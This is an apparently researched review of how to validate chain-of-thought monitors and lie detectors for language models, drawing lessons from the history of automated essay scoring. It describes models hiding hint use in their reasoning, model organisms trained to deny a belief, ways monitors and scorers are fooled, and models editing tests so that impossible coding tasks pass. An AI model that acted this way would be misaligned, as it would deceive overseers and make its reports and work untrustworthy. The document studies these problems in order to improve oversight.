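A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said it was Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. A labeller who assumes that Gemini knows its own identity would call this a lie. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, the model almost always gave its real identity again when told that it could stop role-playing.

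An observer can often infer an animal's belief from its actions because its goal, such as getting food, is fairly obvious. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so its behaviour may fit several combinations of the two. In a plain conversation, the model only makes statements, so there is no other behaviour to check them against.

### Five proposed workarounds

Labels taken from a model's chain of thought identify only deception where the model states its intent. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually correct. But deception without such a statement would be labelled honest, so a monitor that detects only explicit statements of intent would score perfectly. The label and the monitor's verdict would also come from the same text, so their agreement would be weak evidence of validity.

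Smith and colleagues consider four other approaches:

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of intent.** Examples are easier to collect, but a labeller must still establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction.
- **Train a known belief into a model.** The training may fail, so someone has to verify the belief by the same uncertain methods.
- **Study agents at work.** Their actions can contradict their words, but there are also more innocent explanations for what they do.
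- **Hope that detectors built on simple lies generalise.** They might, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception.

They think all five are useful but none is sufficient. They still expect strategic deception to be identifiable in principle, as it is in some animals, and are most hopeful about identifying it in agents in complex environments.

### Models with verified beliefs

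Researchers at AISI have since tried to build better examples. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. For most of them, it found limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly lying about. It also examined a dataset built on the bioweapon pressure described above. If the official answer to a question in that dataset is wrong, a model labelled as lying may have been telling the truth. A checking model disputed the official answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, against 13% of those labelled honest.

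Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. One kind believes that the user is female, reasons accordingly, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers discarded runs whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. Because the models might only have learned to recite it, the researchers also tested them on tasks unlike those in training, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on the newer Qwen model acted on the trained gender in 78% of such cases. An earlier organism from another group, trained to believe that the user was male, did so in 49%.

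This partly answers the objection about belief, because the translation is evidence that does not come from the denial or from a direct question. It also makes a fixed response to a trigger less likely. It does not show that the organisms are acting strategically. They learned to deny the belief by imitating transcripts produced by a prompt, and there is no evidence that the denial serves any goal of theirs. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it false, without requiring an intention to deceive.

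GPT-5.5 Pro read both the reasoning and the answers of these organisms and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its true-positive and true-negative rates) of 0.82. Three detectors that used internal activations or answer probabilities had medians between 0.50 and 0.65, although they had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies induced by prompts. The comparison favours the reasoning monitor, because the researchers kept only runs in which the trace revealed the model's belief. They call the labelling problem circular, because proving that an organism is lying requires a lie detector that works in at least some setting. The 0.82 therefore applies to lies where the trace reveals the belief, and a monitor could do much worse on others.

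In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) respond to Smith and colleagues by dropping intention as a target. They look instead for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for that belief: the conversation clearly establishes a fact that contradicts the statement, the model states that fact once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model did well in training that required it to treat that fact as true.

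Their most informative test uses two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a monitor that reads only the denial has no basis for telling them apart. A probe of the models' internal activations scored a lie higher than an honest denial 99.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the probe responds to something other than the visible text. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the labels rest on the assumption that training instilled a belief, and Smith and colleagues want that assumption verified. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they avoid many, but not all, of the conceptual problems. They also exclude true statements that mislead, so their target is narrower than deception.

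### Labels in research on human lies

In research on human lies, reported accuracy can differ greatly with the method of labelling. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of work on programs that classify people's written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. They searched seven databases and included 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers. Their meta-analysis of 3,653 of these classifiers, tested on 97 datasets, estimated an accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies.

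They graded each study's ground truth and estimated how accuracy varied with that grade, adjusting for the data source, the type of classifier and other features. The predictions below average over those features, including unequal numbers of lies and truths, so they are not directly comparable with the 74.4%.

| Ground truth | Example | Classifiers | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | People describe an object or a mock crime | 294 | 82.2% |
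| Clear but not verifiable | People follow an instruction to lie or tell the truth | 2,673 | 87.9% |
| Directly inferred | A court's decision stands in for the truth | 389 | 77.0% |
| Indirectly inferred | Raters give their impressions | 297 | 12.8% |

Accuracy was thus 5.7 percentage points higher with unverifiable labels than with verifiable ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie may separate the two groups more cleanly than real deception does. But people told to lie often borrow from true experiences, and truthful accounts can contain invented details, so assignment does not guarantee that each label is right.

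The 5.7 points are an association across studies that differ in many ways, and only 21 reports in the analysis had verifiable labels. The 12.8% is far below chance and should not be taken at face value. Nearly all the indirectly inferred labels came from online data that researchers had found rather than produced, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the labelling method from that of the data source.

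A classifier can also score well by detecting how researchers collected the statements. In the most often reused datasets, which appear in 74 of the 289 reports, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. A classifier could distinguish the two sources without learning anything about lying.

Tests of language models often use instructed lies too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that one part of Liars' Bench, a set of labelled model replies, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This is stricter than assigning people to lie because it checks what the model knows, but every lie still follows an instruction. Cooney and colleagues hid such instructions from their reasoning monitor, although a trace may repeat them. As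 with the professor's hint, the evaluator also needs runs that contain the instruction but end in a truthful answer.

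## What machine-scored essays taught about automated scorers

Essay-scoring programs, like reasoning monitors, read a text and score a construct, which for essay scoring is writing ability. Ellis Page, an American educational researcher, pioneered these programs in the 1960s, so they have a long record of validation attempts.

Page called the quality he cared about a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". A computer of his day could not judge whether a student had chosen apt words, but it could count the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. Students with better diction probably use more uncommon words. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that later systems still rely on proxes.

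### How proxies become a score

The best-documented program is e-rater. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) reports that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used it since 1999. ETS runs the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The program measures vocabulary by how rare and long the words are, and organisation and development by the number and length of the essay's parts. It also counts errors in grammar, usage and spelling.

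To set the weights, ETS has people mark a sample of essays and then runs a linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce their marks:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Each $x$ is a feature of the essay and each $b$ is the weight on that feature. A feature gets a high weight if it accompanies good marks in the sample, whether or not it makes writing better. In a timed test, for example, good writers tend to write more, so the regression gives length a positive weight and a weak writer can gain marks by padding.

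### Why agreement with human marks seemed enough

Developers wanted these programs to replace human raters, so they checked whether the two gave the same marks. Bennett and Zhang, two ETS researchers, suggest in their chapter of Drasgow's *Technology and Testing* (2016) that this comparison also appealed to testing officials, who wanted a single number they could explain to the public as scoring methods became more complicated and companies kept them secret.

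A 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation judged essay-scoring programs only by their agreement with human marks, and some commentators concluded that machine and human marks were interchangeable. However, the organisers compared each human rater with one other rater, and each program with a "resolved" mark. For three of the nine sets of marks, the resolved mark was the sum of both raters' marks. A sum is usually more reliable than a single mark, so the programs had an easier target than the human raters on those sets.

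Agreement also depends on what counts as a match. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, summarise a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students. On a six-point scale, e-rater's score was within one point of a human rater's on 93% of essays, while two human raters' scores were that close on 99%. Counting only exact matches, Bennett and Zhang report 48% agreement for e-rater, 20 percentage points below the human figure.

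A program can even agree with human raters better than they agree with each other. In a later study of GRE "issue" essays, which argue for a position on a set topic, e-rater's scores correlated at 0.79 with a human rater's, while two human raters correlated at only 0.74. But this does not make e-rater the better judge. If two equally reliable raters correlate at 0.74, a perfectly consistent measure of what they have in common would correlate with either of them at

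$$\sqrt{0.74} \approx 0.86$$

So e-rater beat the human benchmark while still missing part of what the raters shared.

The raters' own marks may not be a good measure of writing either. Adding two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the topic raised e-rater's correlation with their marks only from 0.79 to 0.80. The researchers concluded that the raters gave content little weight, though the two features may measure content badly. ETS has acknowledged that little research has been published on how raters reach their judgements. If hurried raters also reward length, a program that learns to do the same will agree with them closely.

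### Writers who tried to fool e-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They received a description of e-rater's methods, including the cue words it used, and had to explain why they expected e-rater to mis-score each essay. Two trained readers also scored the essays, without knowing what each writer intended.

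The writers predicted that e-rater would give 30 of the 63 essays higher marks than the readers did, and they were right about 26. Eight of these 26 got marks at least two points higher than the readers' marks. The writers succeeded in only 10 of 24 attempts to get marks that were too low. The most effective trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Essays with faulty logic and rambling also scored well if they used relevant words and complex sentences.

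The two readers' marks on these essays correlated at 0.82, close to the 0.83 to 0.85 between raters in the study of prospective students. But e-rater's correlations with the readers were only 0.42 and 0.37, compared with 0.74 with human raters in the earlier study, where marks were added up over two essays. The tricks thus had little effect on agreement between people but greatly reduced e-rater's agreement with them, a difference that ordinary essays could not have revealed.

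Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail as the only scorer in an important exam. ETS added filters for repetitive and off-topic essays. In Wendler and Bridgeman's 2014 description of the GRE, e-rater served only as a check on a human rater. If the two disagreed, another person read the essay, and the final score always came from people.

By 2020, the GRE averaged the human and machine marks whenever they closely agreed, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes. This new use of the machine score needs its own evidence, because half of any machine error small enough to pass as close agreement would now enter the final mark.

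### Perelman's nonsense essays

In 2014, Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish. They designed it around published descriptions of e-rater's features and needed only four weekly meetings. Perelman told Education Week (2014) that he wanted to show that the scoring programs were not grading human communication.

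He submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. Every one scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. One of the 16 stated that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's 1,000-word limit. This suggests that length helped, but it is impossible to tell how much without the lengths of the 22 lower-scoring essays.

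Bejar and colleagues at ETS tested vocabulary separately by replacing up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that this is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The ETS and BABEL results can both be right, since a few rare words may not be enough to move an essay to the next mark. The ETS experiment tests a small change in one cue, while the BABEL essays use several cues heavily at once, so their effects can't be separated.

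### How ETS replied

ETS responded to the nonsense essays by trying to detect them. Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 of them, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most a 4 or a 5 without raising any warning. The 2016 version gave many of them lower marks, though still much higher than they deserved. The researchers then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it separated 21,851 nonsense essays from 19,409 genuine ones without error. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human raters had given 89 of those 90 the lowest mark or judged them unscorable.

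The classifier worked because the nonsense essays had extreme feature values. Their scores for vocabulary sophistication did not overlap with those of genuine essays. A linear formula keeps adding points as a feature rises, even far beyond the range of the essays used to set its weights. The features that gave the nonsense essays high marks therefore also made them easy to detect.

Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that does not exist, because no student can run BABEL during an exam. But students can learn to pad their essays and memorise rare words, and if they use these tactics in moderation, the detector may not flag their essays. Cahill and colleagues agree that BABEL is an extreme case and that partly nonsensical essays may be harder to identify.

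They also measured how closely an essay's words are related in meaning, which is a more direct test of what was wrong with the nonsense essays. On one task from an English proficiency test, this measure separated nearly all the nonsense essays from the genuine ones. On another, which asked students to summarise two sources, the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

### Frameworks and thresholds

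Testing researchers had been asking for broader evidence since the 1990s. In *Validity and Automated Scoring*, Bennett and Bejar (1997; journal version 1998) argued that developers must validate the scorer together with the definition of the construct, the tasks, the computer interface and the score reports. For example, a scorer that cannot process tables and bullet points will miss part of what students write if the interface lets them use those formats. Removing the formats from the interface makes scoring easier but narrows the writing that the test measures.

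Clauser, Kane and Swanson (2002) applied Kane's chain of inferences to automated scoring. The standards are the same as for any other test, but the scoring method affects which inferences need the most scrutiny. A program that applies one rule to every essay removes disagreement between raters, which strengthens the generalisation inference. But if the rule is wrong, the program repeats the error on every essay it affects, which weakens the scoring and extrapolation inferences.

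Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, called for five kinds of evidence: fit between the scorer and the purpose of the test, agreement with human marks, relations with independent measures, generalisation across tasks, and consequences for test-takers and subgroups. They also set numerical thresholds. Their main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

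$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the proportion of essays that get mark $i$ from the program and mark $j$ from a person, and $E_{ij}$ is the proportion expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Bennett and Zhang caution that this weighting makes agreement look better when disagreements are frequent but small.

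The table compares the thresholds with results for e-rater on GRE issue essays, taken from ETS studies that Bennett and Zhang and Perelman cite.

| Check | Threshold | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa with human marks | At least 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Loss compared with agreement between two people | At most 0.10 | None |
| Difference in average mark, all examinees | At most 0.15 standard deviations | 0.03 to 0.05 |
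| Difference in average mark, any subgroup | At most 0.10 standard deviations | 0.60 for mainland China |

On these figures, e-rater passed every overall check but exceeded the subgroup limit sixfold. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages, which e-rater would score highly but people might recognise as off-topic. Other ETS work found that e-rater penalised grammar errors too lightly and gave too much credit for length. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the subgroup gap was the reason for using e-rater only as a check.

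A scorer that met all four thresholds could still give nonsense a 6, because developers normally calculate these figures from essays written in good faith. Bennett and Zhang also found no published research on whether e-rater's GRE scores predicted performance on other writing tasks, or on how its use affected teaching and learning.

### Applying the record to monitors

A modern language model would probably recognise BABEL's gibberish, but language-model judges respond to other irrelevant cues. A developer can test a monitor with the method that exposed e-rater's cues, by giving people the monitor's full instructions and asking them to produce traces that hide misconduct and innocent traces that look guilty. The developer should report success rates for the two tasks separately, because e-rater was much easier to fool in one direction than the other.

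Cahill and colleagues describe a study in which Higgins and Heilman tried simple tricks, such as reusing words from the question, on three open-source programs that marked short answers. The programs differed greatly in how easily the tricks fooled them, and it was not possible to tell from their designs alone which would be vulnerable. The developer should therefore repeat these tests for each monitor.

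Outside testers also need access to the scorers. Pearson, another testing company, refused to let Perelman try its scorer because he wanted to show that it did not work. Bennett and Zhang question whether companies should keep scoring methods secret when the results affect people's lives.

The numerical thresholds do not transfer directly to monitors. The earlier example monitor, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, has a kappa of 0.85 with the true labels when half the traces contain cheating, well above the 0.70 threshold. When only 1% do, its kappa falls to about 0.25, although its error rates have not changed. The subgroup check is more useful, since a monitor with good average results may still do badly on one language, one type of task or one model's style of reasoning.

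Using a monitor as a check on human judgement would also be harder. In the GRE's 2014 arrangement, a person read every essay, so a mistake by e-rater could at most cause an unneeded extra reading or prevent a needed one. If people read only the traces that a monitor flags, they will find its false alarms but not its misses.

Finally, essay scores can be checked against trained raters, who broadly agree and can see the quality they are judging in the text. Monitoring often lacks a standard this reliable because a trace may leave out the reason for the model's answer. Two experts who see no sign of the professor's influence in a trace could agree that there was none and both be wrong, and a monitor that matched their labels would be wrong too.

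## Tests on cases where the right verdict is known

When human labels are unreliable, an evaluator can construct cases whose correct verdict follows from the way they work. Researchers have used three designs:

| Design | Where the known answer comes from | What the monitor must find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention test | Adding a hint to the prompt changes the answer | Signs that the hint influenced the answer | No single run has a certain label |
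| Process test | Every correct solution passes through a few known steps | Those steps | No false-positive rate |
| Outcome test | The output shows whether the model cheated | Signs of cheating | The rule that defines cheating can be wrong |

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI combined all three in a suite of monitorability tests. OpenAI has said it will report results on the suite when it releases new models and has encouraged other developers to use it. Critics who worked with the released tests in August 2026 called the suite a valuable step forward but found weaknesses in every design.

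### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint experiment in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They took problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, and added features that favoured a particular answer. Sometimes they attributed the answer to an authority, and sometimes they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The models' answers moved towards the favoured option, but their explanations never mentioned the feature.

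If a trace is faithful and describes reasoning in which the hint played no part, removing the hint should leave the answer unchanged. A changed answer therefore shows that the trace was unfaithful. The experiment cannot show that a trace is faithful, because a trace that mentions the hint can still misdescribe how the model used it.

Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The hints were a user's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual mark beside one option, an answer in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged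 it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. After reinforcement learning that increased their use of hints, the models still mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

These rates describe traces, but they also limit how many swayed answers some monitors can catch. A monitor that flags only explicit acknowledgements could have caught at most 39% of the swayed answers from DeepSeek-R1. It might catch more if it also recognised suspiciously convenient arguments.

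Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, although such rates also depend on how the classifier defines an acknowledgement. Across the models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion and 35.5% when it was an earlier answer attributed to the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor that reads only the answer would miss most of them.

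Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend on whether the hint is right. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the model 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in less than 2%. Researchers later ran Chen and colleagues' experiment on thirty models and found that every model acknowledged following wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

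Part of that gap came from bad labels. In this experiment, a model sees a correct hint only on questions it got wrong without one, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. When this happens in a hinted run, the evaluator counts it as unacknowledged hint use, even though the hint may have had no effect. The researchers asked each question five times without the hint and dropped those the model ever got right. The median gap fell to 19 points.

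For many of the newest models in that replication, the developers released only summaries of the reasoning. An outside evaluator who tests a monitor on summaries learns little about how well it would perform on the full traces that the developer's own monitor reads.

### Scoring a monitor without labels for single runs

Turpin, Chen and their colleagues compared one answer given with the hint to one given without it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a change between two runs may be luck. Guan and colleagues instead run each version of a question many times. The critics illustrate the method with a question on which a hint favours B:

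| Answer | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 10% |

By the calculation used earlier for the professor's hint, the share of B answers that the hint accounts for is at least

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.60} = 0.50$$

In 100 hinted runs, 60 answers would be B, and at least 30 of those would be due to the hint. But the model often chose B without the hint too, so nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor the maximum score for true-positive rate on this question if it flags at least half of the 60 runs, whichever ones they are.

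The overall score multiplies the two rates of correct verdicts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. If every label were certain, a monitor that flagged cases at random would score at most 0.25 on average, and one that judged 90% of each kind of case correctly would score 0.81.

The lenient rule for true positives raises the score a monitor can get by guessing. Suppose a monitor flags 55% of runs at random. On the question above, it would usually flag at least half of the B answers and get full marks for true positives. Its true-negative rate would be 0.45, so it would score about 0.45.

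Guessing does far better when the hint has little effect. If the hint raises B only from 30% to 31%, it accounts for at least 1 in 31 of the B answers. With 31 B answers in 100 hinted runs, the monitor needs to flag only one of them. A monitor that flagged 5% of runs at random, without reading them, would usually meet that requirement, and its true-negative rate would be 0.95, so it would score 0.95.

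The suite deals with this by discarding questions on which the hint does not consistently change the answer. It uses one set of runs to choose the questions and another to estimate the score. It also drops a whole dataset if fewer than 10% of the questions remain.

The critics found that few questions survived. They tested three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA. They repeated the selection 100 times on resampled runs to see how stable it was. The ranges below cover the three models.

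| Dataset | Questions | Average share usable | Questions usable every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 19–24% | 7–15 |
| GPQA | 445 | 16–17% | 24–31 |
| MATH | 500 | 3–5% | 2–6 |

MATH would be unusable for all three models under the suite's 10% rule. Even on GPQA, a monitor's score would depend on a small, changing group of questions.

The surviving questions also differ between models. If the hint sways one model mainly on chemistry questions and another mainly on physics questions, a monitor may do better on the first model because the monitor is better at chemistry. Its scores would then be weak evidence about which model's reasoning is easier to monitor. A stronger hint does not solve this problem, because it may leave more usable questions for one model but not for another.

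### Faithful traces that leave out the hint

Some researchers question what a missing acknowledgement proves. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that chains of thought can mislead and are not enough for trustworthy interpretability. They would still use chains of thought for monitoring, but with separate checks of faithfulness.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of that paper, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that most claims of unfaithfulness rely on hint tests, which wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many processes at once, so any short account of it must leave some out. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to look harder for arguments for B. It finds a good one, writes it down and answers B because of it. The trace omits the remark but correctly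 reports the argument that determined the answer.

In a replication of the usual result on three small models, at least 80% of the traces swayed by a hint did not mention it. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed this hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, which check whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

They then generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ swayed traces names the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ swayed traces name it, that chance is

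$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint, one model came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was an answer in the metadata or a visual mark, extra traces made little difference for these models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that models can often report the professor's influence but leave it out of any given trace.

The rise with $k$ is weak evidence for this, because more attempts can only raise the chance of at least one success. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of naming the hint, 16 traces would already give

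$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

The contrast between kinds of hint is more informative, as they point out. For a monitor, though, the relevant value is usually $k = 1$, because it has to judge the one trace the model wrote before answering.

A further experiment supports their main claim more directly. They took traces that the models had written when given the professor's hint, but that didn't mention it, and paired them with the original question without the hint. The models were more likely to give the hinted answer after reading these traces than after reading traces they had written without the hint. This held for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint must have influenced the reasoning in the traces as well as the answers.

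Even so, a monitor may be unable to detect that influence. A trace that supports B because of the professor can look just like one that supports B on the merits. The trace could then pass a test of faithfulness and still contain nothing for a monitor to flag.

Zaman and Srivastava's own judge of whether a trace named the hint was also weak. It agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it flagged named the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that named it. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the traces named the hint, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time. They repeated their comparison with other faithfulness tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

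METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that consistent faithfulness is a very high bar, which most safety analyses may not require. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. On that view, tests using hints that a model can follow without the scratchpad are a poor guide to misconduct that requires it.

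Experiments with harder hints give this some support. Researchers compared simple hints with complex ones that take several steps to decode, measuring how much each raised the rate at which models gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Simple hints raised this rate by 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Complex hints raised it by at most 5 points, and models that followed one wrote out the decoding. Some models may have been unable to decode the complex hints, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would hide their use of a hint they could decode.

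A monitor's score on professor hints should not be used in place of its score on conduct such as sabotaging a large codebase, because that conduct probably requires much more written reasoning.

### Tasks with few solution paths

Process tests use problems that a model can hardly solve without taking particular steps. One example is to find how many steps it takes to get from 22 to 1 if each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one. The sequence runs 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, and reaches 1 after 15 steps. A model that answers 15 has almost certainly worked through these numbers, so the monitor should find them in its trace.

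If the monitor fails to find the steps of the known solution, it has missed a real case, either because the trace omits them or because the monitor overlooked them. The test can therefore measure a true-positive rate. A false-positive rate would require traces in which the model definitely did not use a known solution, which the design doesn't supply. Every correct answer counts as a positive case, and a wrong answer has no clear label because a model that answers 14 may have followed the right sequence and miscounted, or may have done something else.

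A monitor that always reported finding a known solution would therefore be right every time. The evaluator could create negative cases by deleting the key steps from some traces, but the monitor might then learn to recognise the gaps left by editing.

The list of known solutions must also be complete. For competition mathematics or graduate-level science, experts have to write out every valid approach, which is expensive. If they overlook one, or a model finds a new one, the monitor may correctly report that the trace contains none of the listed solutions, and the test will count this as an error. This will happen more often as models get better at finding solutions that experts have not thought of.

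Computer-generated problems like the number sequence avoid the cost of expert labels, since a program can list the required steps. They also need a model that usually gets the answer right, because wrong answers can't be scored. The critics conclude that process tests show, at best, how well a model spells out its reasoning steps. That is useful evidence that a trace is complete, but a model that writes out all its arithmetic might still leave out a plan to mislead the user.

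### Tasks whose outcome reveals the property

The critics think only outcome tests can show whether a monitor catches misbehaviour. One such test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret, malicious one. The evaluator can check whether the malicious task succeeded and compare the result with the monitor's verdict.

OpenAI's suite includes coding tasks that are meant to be impossible without cheating. The model must write a program that passes a set of tests, including one that limits the program's length or running time. Guan and colleagues set this limit by dividing the length or running time of an existing solution by a scaling factor, which is between 5 and 15 for ordinary length limits. If the model passes every test, they assume that it cheated, for example by editing the tests.

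This assumption fails if the existing solution is much longer than it needs to be. One solution had 1,317 characters, mostly because it included a long general-purpose routine for finding the smallest numbers in a list. Dividing its length by 13.7 gave an "impossible" limit of 96 characters, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the problem honestly in 93.

In another task, the limit was stricter, at 20 characters. The same model decided that this must be a mistake, raised the limit in the test file to 2,000 and wrote a working program. The critics lean towards calling this cheating but find the model's arguments in some such cases fairly convincing. They would have preferred the model to explain the problem and ask the user what to do, but the task did not allow that.

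They recreated the tasks and ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash five times on each. Some versions had tighter limits and an added instruction not to modify the tests.

| Limit | Runs | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 250 | 24 (9.6%) |
| Length, with warning | 250 | 10 (4.0%) |
| Running time | 125 | 24 (19.2%) |
| Running time, with warning | 125 | 14 (11.2%) |

One of the critics then read every run that had passed. In the running-time tasks with a warning, all 14 solutions were genuine. The suite would have labelled them all as cheating, so a monitor that correctly flagged none of them would have had a true-positive rate of zero.

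The researchers scored the same monitor model under different definitions of cheating. The broadest counted every run that passed all the tests, while the narrowest counted only runs in which the model being monitored cheated with no justification or a bad one. On both sets of length-limited tasks, the score was about 17 percentage points higher under the narrowest definition than under the broadest, although the monitor's verdicts were the same. On the running-time tasks without a warning, the score stayed at zero because the monitor flagged none of the relevant runs.

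Suppose, for example, that 20 runs pass every test, 15 by cheating and 5 honestly, and a monitor flags 12 runs, all of them cheating. Its true-positive rate is 60% if the evaluator labels all 20 runs as cheating, but 80% if the evaluator removes the honest ones.

The 17-point rise comes partly from removing honest solutions, which corrects an error in the labels, and partly from removing cases with a good excuse, which changes what the monitor is meant to detect. The higher score is therefore not necessarily the better estimate. A developer who wants to know about every edited test would count the excused cases as cheating and accept the lower score. The critics' figures also come from few runs, one person's judgement and a single model in both roles.

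Making the tasks more clearly impossible would not solve the problem, because a model has more reason to treat an absurd limit as a typo. Tests that contradict each other have the same problem. The critics expect similar trouble with other outcome tests, since an evaluator usually needs a rule of thumb to decide whether the output has the property.

Even with correct labels, a test's results depend on which cases it includes. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the evaluators generated them. The critics want tests based on real incidents, which AI companies have presumably recorded in large numbers. They doubt that companies will release these records, and suggest a public database where users could submit examples. Someone would have to verify the submissions,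 and the examples would cover only misconduct that people had noticed.

### Where simple classifiers did better

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine objective tasks to test methods for analysing chains of thought. Most labels came from repeated runs. For one task, they cut a trace short and had the model continue it 50 times. They labelled the trace as about to end only if the model soon stopped reasoning in at least 45 of the 50 continuations, and discarded unclear cases.

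The researchers compared GPT-5.2, acting as a monitor, with much simpler classifiers trained for each task. Some were probes of the monitored model's activations. Another used only the text of the trace, weighting each word by how often it appeared there and how rare it was in other traces. They tested every method in distribution, on material like that used to develop it, and out of distribution, on material from a different subject.

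The difference was largest when the methods had to predict whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every probe had an AUC above 0.90 when developed on other subjects. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.50. The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance. They answered "yes" at least 93% of the time, although only half of the traces were about to end.

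Another task used a Stanford professor's opinion as a hint, much as in earlier examples. The table gives the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, adjusted for runs that would have matched the hint anyway. The new material was a set of everyday physical problems, such as removing marker from wood.

| Method | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, given no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
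| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

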